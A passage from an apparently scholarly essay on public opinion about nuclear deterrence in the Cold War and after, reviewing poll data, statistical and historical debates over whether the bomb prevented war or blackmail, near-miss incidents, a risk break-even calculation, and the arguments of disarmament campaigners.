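Much of the American research was about what people thought a nuclear war would be like. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments going back to 1945. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent of Americans thought the armed forces would protect them completely from an atomic attack, or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s people no longer thought so, and the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor had risen from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent.

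*Public mood* (Yankelovich and Doble, 1984) likewise found that Americans thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Most opposed communism, but their view of the Soviet Union had become more nuanced, and the paper concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control.

Americans had thus stopped believing that defences would protect them in a nuclear war, but they may still have believed that deterrence could prevent one. People who expected to die in such a war would want it prevented, and might have trusted either missiles or treaties to do that.

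Most people did not think much about nuclear weapons. In a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske describes, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and in Chicago they put it at one in two. Yet the typical adult seldom worried, according to a 1983 review that Fiske relies on, in which the psychologists Kramer, Kalick and Milburn examined four decades of polls. Fiske compares the public with a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and went on with her normal life. Most Americans did nothing about nuclear weapons beyond telling pollsters what they thought. One reason Fiske suggests is that there was no evidence that people expected their actions to make any difference.

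Americans also preferred stopping together to disarming alone. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* of 1,547 adults, conducted that autumn, more than half said the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union agreed to stop too. Only minorities wanted it to stop, or to keep building, whatever the Soviets did. Fiske puts support for a mutual freeze at 77 per cent and finds that it hardly varied with age, sex, income or education.

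Most registered voters also thought the United States had "enough nuclear weapons to protect ourselves". In a Yankelovich, Skelly and White poll in October 1982, 71 per cent said so. By December, TIME reported, the figure had fallen to 59 per cent, a drop well outside the margin of error. Reagan had gone on television in the meantime to argue for a new missile. The poll question was only about how many weapons were needed, on the assumption that they protect people. Reagan framed the issue the same way, and on those terms a president could change many people's minds within two months.

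### The allies under the umbrella

West Germans, by contrast, had no bomb of their own, relied on extended deterrence and lived where a war would probably begin. In polls collected in Rattinger's *The Federal Republic of Germany*, the Institut für Demoskopie asked six times between 1976 and 1981 whether deterrence was the best way to prevent an attack from the East, provided the West had sufficient armaments. Agreement fell from 58 to 50 per cent, while disagreement stayed between 21 and 25 per cent. The question did not mention nuclear weapons, and Rattinger suspects that support would have been lower if it had.

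Surveys by the armed forces' own research institute in 1977, 1979 and 1980 give some grounds for that suspicion. Of those who answered, about three-quarters wanted West Germany to use force to resist an attack. Support dropped to about 60 per cent if the fighting would be mainly on German soil, and to about a fifth if it meant using nuclear weapons there.

Rattinger offers two explanations. People may have accepted nuclear weapons as a means of preventing war but rejected them as a means of fighting one, which would be a coherent position. Or they may simply have liked the word "defence" and agreed less with each unpleasant detail the interviewer added. If the first explanation is right, campaigners would have to rebut the argument that nuclear weapons prevent war, whereas under the second they would mostly need to tell people the unpleasant details. Rattinger did not think the surveys could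 settle which was right.

Pollsters also asked West Germans a version of the "red or dead" question. In 1955 they divided almost evenly, with 33 per cent for defending democracy even in a nuclear war and 36 per cent for avoiding war even if that meant a communist government. By July 1981, 30 per cent were for defending democracy and 45 per cent for avoiding war. Few people can have liked either option, and in 1981 a quarter chose neither.

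The wording of poll questions had its most striking effect on West German support for NATO's plan to station new missiles while negotiating with the Soviet Union. In May 1981 the Institut für Demoskopie described the plan in simple terms and asked whether it was a good one. Fifty-three per cent said yes and 20 per cent said no. In the same month another institute, Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, asked people to choose between negotiating and deploying, and 67 per cent wanted immediate negotiations with no new Western missiles. Supporters and opponents of the plan could each have cited a majority. Only 9 per cent of West Germans could describe the plan correctly that month, so most were reacting to what the interviewer had just told them.

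Rattinger's *The Development and Structure of West German Public Opinion on Security Issues* reports a 1987 survey for the defence ministry. In it, 51 per cent supported nuclear deterrence on the ground that conventional war would otherwise be more likely, while 47 per cent wanted to abolish nuclear weapons immediately. But when asked separately whether war in Europe would become more likely without nuclear weapons, only 26 per cent said it would. Forty-one per cent said it would not, and a third did not know or would not answer. Even if everyone in the 26 per cent supported deterrence, about half of its supporters did not say, when asked directly, that it made war less likely.

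One of Rattinger's explanations is that unsure people prefer to err on the safe side. Keeping a weapon may look like the cautious choice if you do not know whether it is preventing a war and a mistake would be irreversible. If so, campaigners could not have won these people over by creating doubt. Judging by the same survey, they might have done better by offering a replacement. Sixty-four per cent would have abolished nuclear weapons and spent more on conventional forces, against 28 per cent who preferred to keep the weapons and the existing budget. Among supporters of the Greens, the party closest to the peace movement, 90 per cent thought West Germany spent too much on defence, yet 77 per cent accepted this exchange.

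Public acceptance of nuclear weapons was weaker in some smaller allied countries. In *The Public and Atlantic Defense*, Flynn and Rattinger compared seven NATO members in the early 1980s and concluded that majorities in most of them accepted nuclear weapons as a necessary evil. They found deep-seated rejection only among certain parts of the population in Norway and the Netherlands. TIME's *Disarming Threat to Stability* put opposition to the new missiles at 68 per cent in the Netherlands and 39 per cent in West Germany, where 29 per cent were in favour and the rest undecided. Norwegians disliked nuclear weapons, but their attachment to NATO was stronger. People in these smaller countries may have seen the alliance as the benefit and the weapons as an unwelcome condition of membership.

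### Low on the list of worries

Few voters in any of these countries ranked defence among their main concerns. From 1980 to 1987, between 70 and 89 per cent of people in Britain told Gallup that unemployment was the most urgent problem facing the government. Defence reappeared on the list in November 1980 and peaked in December 1983, when 34 per cent chose it as the next most urgent problem.

The pollster MORI let people name several important issues. On average, 30.1 per cent named nuclear weapons in 1983, 18.1 per cent in 1987 and 1.5 per cent in 1991, according to *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The annual figure has stayed close to 1.5 per cent ever since. It was below 5 per cent even in 2003, when the government was citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction to justify a war.

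West Germans cared less about defence than the size of their demonstrations might suggest. In the polls that Rattinger collected from 1968 to 1982, defence and national security never made up more than 2 per cent of the answers about the country's most important problems. Maintaining peace accounted for 9 per cent in February 1982, and the economy for 54 per cent. Americans also put the economy first in 1982, but about a quarter named war or the arms race as the country's biggest foreign-policy problem, more than named any other. Four years earlier, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs had recorded hardly any mentions of war.

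Flynn and Rattinger point out that people often rate a public good as unimportant when its supply seems assured. A low ranking could therefore mean that voters felt well protected, or that they cared little about protection. Either way, it probably helped governments, since people who are not thinking about an issue rarely demand a change.

### Since the Cold War

If people valued the bomb because they feared an enemy, they should have valued it less once the enemy disappeared, and to some extent they did. The best evidence is the British Social Attitudes question about whether Britain's own nuclear weapons make it safer, because interviewers have repeated it for forty years. The Independent's *Two-thirds say nuclear weapons make UK safer* reports that the share saying "safer" fell from 60 per cent in 1983 to 45 per cent in 1994, when 37 per cent said the opposite. In the results published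 in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 65 per cent said "safer", with 87 per cent of Conservative supporters and 60 per cent of Labour supporters taking that view.

Between 1990 and 2023, support for unilateral disarmament fell from 28 to 23 per cent, and support for multilateral disarmament fell from 69 to 56 per cent. Almost everyone chose one or the other in 1990, but about a fifth of the public chose neither in 2023. The renewed sense of danger seems to have reduced support for multilateral disarmament as well, which one would not have expected from the polls of the 1950s.

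German opinion changed more abruptly. Horovitz and Onderco (2023) report that in 2016, 85 per cent of Germans wanted American nuclear weapons withdrawn from their country, but in 2022 more than half wanted them to stay. Horovitz and Onderco expected the change to be short-lived because they saw it as a reaction to Russian threats at the time. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North Korea and depends on an American guarantee of protection. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, which is more than most Europeans have asked for. This may reflect doubts about the American guarantee as well as fear of the North.

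Americans look like an exception. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) asked them whether the development of nuclear weapons had made the world and the United States more or less safe. Sixty-nine per cent said it had made the world less safe, and 10 per cent said safer. The result was closer for the United States itself, with 47 per cent saying less safe and 26 per cent saying safer (Rascius, 2025, *Was dropping atomic bombs on Japan justified?*).

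These figures are not directly comparable with the British 65 per cent, and they do not show that Americans have lost faith in deterrence. Pew asked about the development of nuclear weapons in general, which includes Russia's and North Korea's, while the British survey asked about Britain's own. A person may wish that nobody had invented the bomb and still want their country to keep it while others have it. YouGov found that 56 per cent of Americans wanted the nuclear-armed countries to give up their weapons only if all of them did so, a preference that has hardly changed in seventy years. Another 12 per cent wanted them to disarm regardless, and 14 per cent wanted the weapons kept.

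### Did belief follow the threat?

Coward thought that most British support for nuclear weapons came from fear of the Soviet Union, and there is a fair amount of support for this in the polls. In February 1968, 49 per cent of the British public saw Russia as a military threat, and that June 38 per cent told Gallup they agreed with people who wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. By 1980, 85 per cent saw a military threat and only 21 per cent thought it a good idea to give up the weapons whatever other countries did. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough. Support for unilateral disarmament then reached 34 per cent in January 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms proposals were making the Soviet Union look less dangerous.

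Other results from the same period do not fit the idea that belief in the bomb depended on fear of Moscow. In November 1986 slightly more people in Britain named America than Russia as the greater threat to world peace, by 37 per cent to 33. Yet in December, 44 per cent said that Britain's weapons reduced the risk of nuclear attack, the highest figure in the six polls that Gallup had taken since 1980. In West Germany, perceived communist threat averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3 in the years up to 1984, but fell below 1.2 in 1987. By Rattinger's account, support for deterrence declined only slightly between 1985 and 1987.

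Fear of war also differs from fear of an enemy, and it did not reliably increase support for arms. In August 1950, during the Korean War, 78 per cent of the British public wanted to spend more on defence. In April 1961, 53 per cent saw "much danger of war", but there was no comparable demand for more spending. Coward suggests that people felt Britain itself was under threat in 1950, but in 1961 saw a quarrel between the superpowers that British forces could do little about. People may also have been losing confidence in a policy that relied on nuclear weapons.

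The Soviet threat therefore explains some of the change in opinion, but not why so many people felt safer with the bomb to begin with. The share of British people who felt safer with it fell by 15 points between 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and 1994, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Even then, more people felt safer with the bomb than felt less safe.

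## Did nuclear weapons in fact protect people?

Whether nuclear weapons protected people depends on how many wars and acts of blackmail they prevented, and on how close they came to causing a nuclear war. Historians and political scientists still disagree about both. Opinion polls can't settle the question, because they can only show whether people felt safer with the bomb.

### The long peace

The main evidence that nuclear weapons protected people is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a war against each other. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the long peace. International Policy Digest quotes a 1986 article in which he described the Cold War as the longest period of stability among the great powers in the twentieth century. The Second World War had begun only 21 years after the First ended. By 1986 the world had gone 41 years without a third, and almost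 as many years have passed since without one.

According to E-International Relations, Gaddis gave nuclear weapons part of the credit for keeping the peace because they made leaders less optimistic about going to war. Many of the leaders who went to war in 1914 had expected a short and decisive war, and nobody could expect that of a nuclear one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order* similarly argues that governments had less reason to gamble on a clever plan to surprise an enemy, because no one could doubt what nuclear weapons would do.

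The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was even more confident. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero". Waltz thought the exact balance of forces hardly mattered, because even a weak nuclear state could deter a strong one.

This peace held only among the great powers. Millions of people died in the same decades in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and elsewhere, often from weapons a superpower had supplied. If nuclear weapons did keep the peace, they protected people in Hamburg and Chicago far more than people in Seoul or Hanoi.

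Mueller (1988), also a political scientist, argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the postwar world might have turned out much the same without the bomb. Nuclear weapons can only have prevented a third world war if there would otherwise have been one, and Mueller doubted that. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. Memories of the First World War had not prevented the Second, but the countries that started the Second had wanted more territory. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a world war, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolution, subversion and civil war, and had always been wary of provoking a large war with the major Western powers.

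Mueller also thought that American industry alone would have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Even if the Red Army had overrun the continent, it could not have stopped the United States from rearming across the Atlantic and fighting its way back, as the Americans had done after 1941. Stalin knew what American factories could do because his army had depended on them. During the war the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots, along with more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier.

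The Korean War is hard to reconcile with the claim that nuclear weapons deterred aggression. In 1950 the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons, yet Stalin ordered, or at least accepted, North Korea's attack on the South. Mueller believed that the American decision to fight back discouraged further attacks of this kind, and would have done so even if nuclear weapons had never existed.

Mueller's own account of the world wars weakens his case. He writes that the leaders who started them did not want long wars of attrition but thought they could avoid them. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite American industrial strength. A Soviet leader with no nuclear weapons to worry about might have made a similar mistake in a crisis over Berlin. Mueller compares nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and another world war to jumping from the 5th, and says that anyone who finds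 life even minimally satisfying is very unlikely to do either. But governments that go to war rarely expect disaster. They think they can avoid it, and more of them would take that risk if the worst they faced was another world war without nuclear weapons.

Mueller allowed that nuclear weapons might be useful if a lucky and aggressive fanatic like Hitler took over a major power, and he called this extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. Many supporters of the bomb wanted it for that reason. Engelsberg Ideas quotes Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, saying in 1990 that evil people would always be born and that "you have to consider the worst thing". But nuclear weapons would not have deterred every such leader. A nuclear threat might have stopped Hitler in 1939, when he was gambling on quick victories. By 1945 he had nothing left to lose, and Churchill had admitted that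 deterrence did not cover a dictator in that mood.

As Mueller acknowledged, nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, a later statement of his position, objects that nuclear strategy rests on "a grand counterfactual", but the claim that the bomb was irrelevant rests on one too. Mueller makes a good case that a third world war was less likely than Churchill's generation feared. It is harder to believe that the prospect of losing every major city within hours didn't make leaders any more cautious.

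### Counting wars

Several political scientists have tried to address this argument by comparing states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not. In most of this research, each observation is a pair of states in a particular year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999. The researcher estimates whether some kinds of pair fight more often than others, after allowing for other causes of war.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war between two states were much lower when both had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, military disputes and war were more likely. He also found support for the stability–instability paradox, the idea that two states that feel safe from all-out war will take more risks in smaller clashes.

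These results seemed to support Waltz, at least where both sides had the bomb. But Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which is not believable. Such estimates often appear when one group in the data has no wars, because a standard regression then has no finite answer and the software stops at some enormous number.

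Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars. They also found no significant difference in smaller conflicts, contrary to the stability–instability paradox. Nuclear weapons may still have had an effect, since a real one can easily go undetected with so few cases.

The first five nuclear powers make only ten pairs, and three of those pairs were Western allies who were unlikely to fight anyway. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to war in any year, a figure invented for the example, all ten would get through 40 years without a war about two times in three, even if nuclear weapons made no difference. Whether nuclear states have ever fought a war also depends on how researchers classify one conflict. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear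 weapons, Indian and Pakistani troops fought at Kargil in Kashmir. About a thousand of them died, which is close to the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war.

Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one state had the bomb. They suggest that states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons. Suh (2023) challenged this finding in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, arguing that it depended on including every possible pair of states, even those with little to fight about, such as Bolivia and Nepal, and on pooling these very different pairs. When Suh handled the differences in other ways, the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners weakened. The evidence for deterrence held up, as nuclear-armed states were still less likely to be targets in military disputes.

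Of these results, Suh's comes closest to what Western governments promised their voters. But most military disputes are minor, so it does not show that the bomb prevented an invasion.

Nuclear weapons may also have moved some of the fighting to other countries. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies had mixed results because they neglected indirect conflict, such as two states backing opposite sides in another country's war. They find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in this kind of conflict. Voters in the West could reasonably have called this protection, but it did not protect the people doing the fighting.

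### Did the bomb protect countries from blackmail?

Fear of nuclear blackmail gave voters a reason to keep the bomb even if they did not expect a war. If nuclear threats seldom work, that fear was exaggerated, and a country could give up its weapons with less risk than ministers claimed.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By this standard, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and states without them 32 per cent. Nuclear states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 per cent of the time.

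After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers in how often their threats succeeded. The data show no advantage from having the bomb, but they also do not show that it makes threats less effective. The result was the same under a looser definition of success, which allowed up to 100 deaths and partial compliance.

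Their explanation is that a state's nuclear threat is rarely credible when the state itself is not in danger. Carrying out the threat would isolate it internationally and might persuade other countries to build their own bombs. Iran kept its American hostages in 1979 despite the American arsenal, and in 1982 Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands when nuclear-armed Britain demanded it.

Some of the supposed successes are doubtful too. President Truman thought a nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, and Eisenhower believed one had moved the Chinese towards peace in Korea in 1953. Mueller cites McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, whose reassessment found that neither threat had been communicated very well. Bundy gave more weight to the Iranian government's manoeuvres in the first case and to Stalin's death in the second.

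Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons. He examined crises between nuclear-armed states and asked whether the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He reasoned that the stronger side expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a slightly greater risk of one, and its opponent will tend to give way first.

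In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), part of an exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig reports that states with nuclear superiority achieved their basic goals in crises 53 per cent of the time, and inferior states 15 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that he had inflated the number of observations, since his 52 cases came from only 20 crises. Kroenig replied that counting each participant was standard practice, and that the result was much the same if he counted crises. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55 per cent), and at least one inferior state did so in 4 (20 per cent). With so few crises, a historian who judged three or four of them differently could find a much smaller gap.

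Each side criticised the other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann complain that about 85 per cent of the crises in the collection Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. One entry counts the rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Kroenig (2013) had earlier objected that some of their results implied weak states are better at coercion than strong ones, which he found incredible. He also questioned whether anyone can separate threats meant to change a situation from threats meant to preserve it. Threats in the Cuban missile crisis could be either, depending on whether the status quo is the situation before or after the Soviet missiles arrived.

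Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings are more relevant to the argument over unilateral disarmament, because they cover threats by nuclear states against states without the bomb. But there are very few historical examples of what British voters feared, a Soviet ultimatum to a disarmed country with no American protection. Yugoslavia was close to that position in 1949, after breaking with Stalin, and it defied a Soviet threat, though the Soviet Union was only then acquiring its first bomb. In 1968, Czechoslovakia refused to reverse its political reforms, and the Soviet Union sent in tanks. Britain faced threats even though it had the bomb. Kroenig notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made explicit nuclear threats against London during the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain withdrew, although it was also under heavy pressure from the United States.

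### Why better statistics may not settle it

The disagreement over blackmail is typical of the field. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crises, and that the findings are sensitive to the choice of cases, methods and coding. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) also describes the statistical results on nuclear superiority as conflicting.

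The bomb's effect is hard to measure partly because countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to build one, and they would probably have had more conflicts than safer countries even without one. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the bomb look less effective than it is, just as heart medicine can look harmful when the people who take it are compared with healthier people who don't. Researchers can adjust for the dangers they can measure, but not for everything that made a government want the bomb.

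States also choose which crises to enter. If a weak country gives way whenever a nuclear power hints at what it wants, the blackmail has worked, but researchers have no open threat to record. The threats on record would then be mostly those made to countries that had decided to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states were more likely to make demands over territory or leadership, where a target might be especially stubborn. Such demands made up 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands, against 72 per cent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann also used a model that estimated the chance that a state would make a threat together with the chance that the threat would succeed. Their conclusion did not change, but a model of unspoken threats has to rely on assumptions about cases that nobody can observe.

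Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think that neither side in the debate has properly accounted for how states come to be in a crisis. When both states could have stayed out, those that enter tend to be well matched in strength and commitment, so the size of their arsenals should not predict who wins. The arsenals should matter when a nuclear threat takes the target by surprise, as in Japan in 1945, because the target has had no chance to stay out. A draft of the same research, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear coercion at 30 per cent, which suggests that blackmail was a real possibility but would usually have failed.

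In *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, the historian Francis Gavin (2014) makes a more basic objection. He compares these studies with research on smoking and cancer, where averages are useful and researchers have vastly more than 52 or 210 cases. Nuclear crises are few, and one of them could matter more than all the others combined. Gavin would rather understand the American–Soviet standoff of 1958 to 1962 than average it with confrontations over Haiti or El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may have played no part. He adds that statistics cannot capture the crises that never happened because a state was deterred from starting them, which would be deterrence's greatest successes.

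### Close calls

Nuclear weapons may have prevented a war, but they could also have started one by mistake. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the world escaped devastating strikes on more than a few occasions through little more than luck.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know it was carrying a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and according to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that others, including a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed the captain down. Other Soviet veterans have disputed Orlov's account of how close the captain came to firing.

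On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off while officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

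A defender of deterrence can argue that someone checked the evidence in each of these incidents, and that in 1979 and 1983 several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile. A critic can reply that a different captain or duty officer might have acted differently. Both could be right. The incidents show that the danger was above zero, but nobody knows whether each alarm had a one-in-ten or a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ending in war.

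Some of the danger came from the effort to make deterrence work. Governments kept missiles ready to launch, so officers had only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

### How much risk would the benefit justify?

Suppose that nuclear weapons did prevent wars. They still saved lives on balance only if the wars they prevented would have killed more people than the nuclear risk they created, and a simple formula makes this comparison. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a major conventional war in a world without nuclear arsenals, and *b* the chance in a world with them. Let *C* be the number of people such a war would kill, *N* the number a nuclear war would kill, and *r* the yearly chance of nuclear war that the arsenals add. On average, the arsenals save lives if

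r × N < (a − b) × C,

which is the same as

r < (a − b) × C ÷ N.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear arsenals cut the yearly chance of a major conventional war from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, that such a war would kill 50 million people, and that a nuclear war would kill 500 million. The arsenals then prevent an average of 750,000 deaths a year from conventional war (1.5 per cent of 50 million). A 0.15 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war would cause the same number of deaths on average. The arsenals therefore save lives on average if they add less than 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of nuclear war, and cause more deaths than they prevent if they add more.

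The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of this table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed input | Highest added yearly risk at which arsenals still save lives |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| The chance of conventional war without arsenals is 4% | 0.35% |
| The chance of conventional war without arsenals is 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Arsenals cut the chance of conventional war only to 1% | 0.10% |
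| A conventional war kills 100 million | 0.30% |
| A nuclear war kills 100 million | 0.75% |
| A nuclear war kills 5 billion | 0.015% |

Someone who agrees with Waltz that nuclear weapons make conventional war much less likely could accept a fair amount of nuclear risk. Mueller thought the weapons made little difference to the chance of conventional war, as in the 0.6 per cent row, and anyone who shares his view could accept hardly any nuclear risk. Mueller was not alarmed, because he thought the danger from the weapons was also small.

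The near-accidents do not give a usable figure for the added risk. If a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a nuclear war, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and the arsenals in the original example save lives overall. If the chance is one in fifty, the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, and the arsenals cause more deaths than they prevent. Nobody knows enough about how Petrov's superiors would have reacted to say which chance is closer to the truth.

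Eighty years without a nuclear war do not settle the matter either. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, well above the break-even point in the example, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. The long peace is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the yearly chance of a major conventional war were 2 per cent, 80 years would pass without one about one time in five, and if it were 0.5 per cent, about two times in three. So the absence of a third world war should raise a person's confidence in deterrence, but not enough to convince someone who began with serious doubts.

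The formula leaves out things that many voters cared about. It puts no value on freedom from foreign rule, which mattered more than survival to those who would rather be dead than red. It also doesn't count the future generations who would never be born if a nuclear war ended civilisation. If nuclear weapons encourage proxy wars, as Atwell and Logan's results suggest, the resulting deaths should be subtracted from the 750,000. The formula also compares a world with nuclear arsenals to a world without any, but a British voter considering unilateral disarmament was deciding about only one of the smaller arsenals. Scrapping it would have left most of the danger, and possibly most of the protection, in place.

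It was easier for governments to persuade voters that nuclear weapons protected them than to prove it. Voters could see that there had been no third world war, but they knew much less about the danger of one. The 1979 false alarm quickly reached the newspapers, whereas the stories of Petrov and the nuclear torpedo came out only after the Cold War. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* concludes that, despite the confident theories, we don't really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war. A minister in 1983 could say that deterrence had kept the peace for almost forty years, and a campaigner could say that the country had been lucky, but neither could show what would have happened without nuclear weapons.

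## How did campaigners answer the promise of safety?

Campaigners could not prove that deterrence had failed to keep the peace, so most of them used arguments that did not depend on proving it. Some said the weapons put people in danger, and others proposed another way to defend the country. The American freeze campaign left deterrence in place and tried to stop the arsenals from growing. Churches, and later the supporters of the ban treaty, judged the weapons by what they would do to people. Nearly every campaign also talked about what else the money spent on weapons could buy. One speaker might use several of these arguments in an evening, but voters would have to give up very different things depending on which they accepted.

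### Weapons that attract an attack

On 30 January 1980, seven weeks after NATO decided to station cruise missiles in Western Europe, *The Times* printed a letter from Michael Howard, the Oxford professor of the history of war. Howard thought the missiles made it "highly possible" that the Soviet Union would strike Britain to destroy them. He wanted serious civil defence, because a government whose people could not endure such a strike might be unable to retaliate, and Soviet leaders would know it. Without civil defence, he wrote, the British deterrent would be an "expensive bluff".

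Thompson (1980), in *Protest and Survive*, built his case on Howard's admission that he expected the missiles to draw an attack. Thompson argued that they therefore made little sense as protection for the people living near them. NATO planned to put about 160 in Britain, and the likely bases included Upper Heyford, less than 15 miles from Oxford, and Lakenheath, about 20 miles from Cambridge. The defence secretary, Francis Pym, said that the Russians could not destroy the missiles if they were scattered. Thompson replied that the Russians would then have to scatter their warheads too, across much of England.

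The United States also owned the missiles, and its president would decide whether to launch them. Thompson believed that some American planners hoped to confine a nuclear war to Europe, though he thought any such war would spread. He worried that the United States might fire the missiles from British soil in a war the British had not chosen, whereas Sandys had worried in 1957 that a future American government might not use its weapons to defend Britain.

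Thompson granted that deterrence might have prevented a major war in Europe, but he called it "a degenerative state" because it grew more dangerous with time. He cited the Pope's figure that 200 weapons could destroy the world's major cities, yet the nuclear powers had built about 50,000. Planners had once talked only of preventing a nuclear war, but had begun to talk of fighting and winning one. Thompson concluded that a general nuclear war was probable and becoming more so.

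Thompson wanted Britain to act unilaterally by leaving NATO's nuclear strategy, scrapping its Polaris missile submarines, closing the nuclear bases and refusing the cruise missiles. Movements in other countries would put similar demands to their own governments, until all of Europe from Poland to Portugal was free of nuclear weapons. He did not expect the Soviet Union to respond at once. He also addressed the "red or dead" question, answering that the death of 15 or 20 million people was not preferable to an occupation from which the country might one day recover.

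Pym told the Commons that siting a weapon in a place did not make it more vulnerable, since everyone would be vulnerable in a nuclear holocaust. A better reply is that Thompson was describing what would happen after deterrence had failed. The danger to a British town is the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that the war reaches that town. If, to use invented numbers, a nearby missile base raised the chance of the war reaching the town from 50 to 90 per cent, the town would still be safer with the base if the missiles cut the chance of war by more than 44 per cent. Howard had conceded that the missiles would attract an attack, but neither he nor Thompson could say how much the missiles changed the chance of war.

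The argument that missile bases made nearby places targets was more persuasive against cruise missiles than against Polaris, because an enemy could attack a submarine at sea without bombing Oxfordshire. British voters also had more confidence in their own missiles than in the American ones.

### Defending the country without the bomb

Ministers had said since 1957 that there was no protection against Soviet aggression other than nuclear deterrence. In *Defence without the bomb* (1983), the Alternative Defence Commission tried to provide one. The commission, which a charitable trust had set up, assumed that Britain should reject nuclear weapons and asked what should replace them. It favoured conventional forces that could inflict losses heavy enough to deter an invasion, with organised civil resistance to an occupation as a fallback.

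A nuclear threat deters by raising an attacker's expected loss. A strong conventional defence works mainly by reducing the expected gain, since an invader who expects to get stuck in a minefield can expect to gain little. A conventional defence is also more credible, because armies usually do fight invaders, whereas an enemy may doubt that a government would start a nuclear war over a border town.

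West Germans produced the most proposals of this kind. *Alternative Defence*, a chapter on West Germany's armed forces, explains that the country hosted most of NATO's ground troops, which faced the main forces of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and had the most intense opposition to the new missiles. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) describes a detailed plan by a group of soldiers, politicians and scientists that Unterseher chaired.

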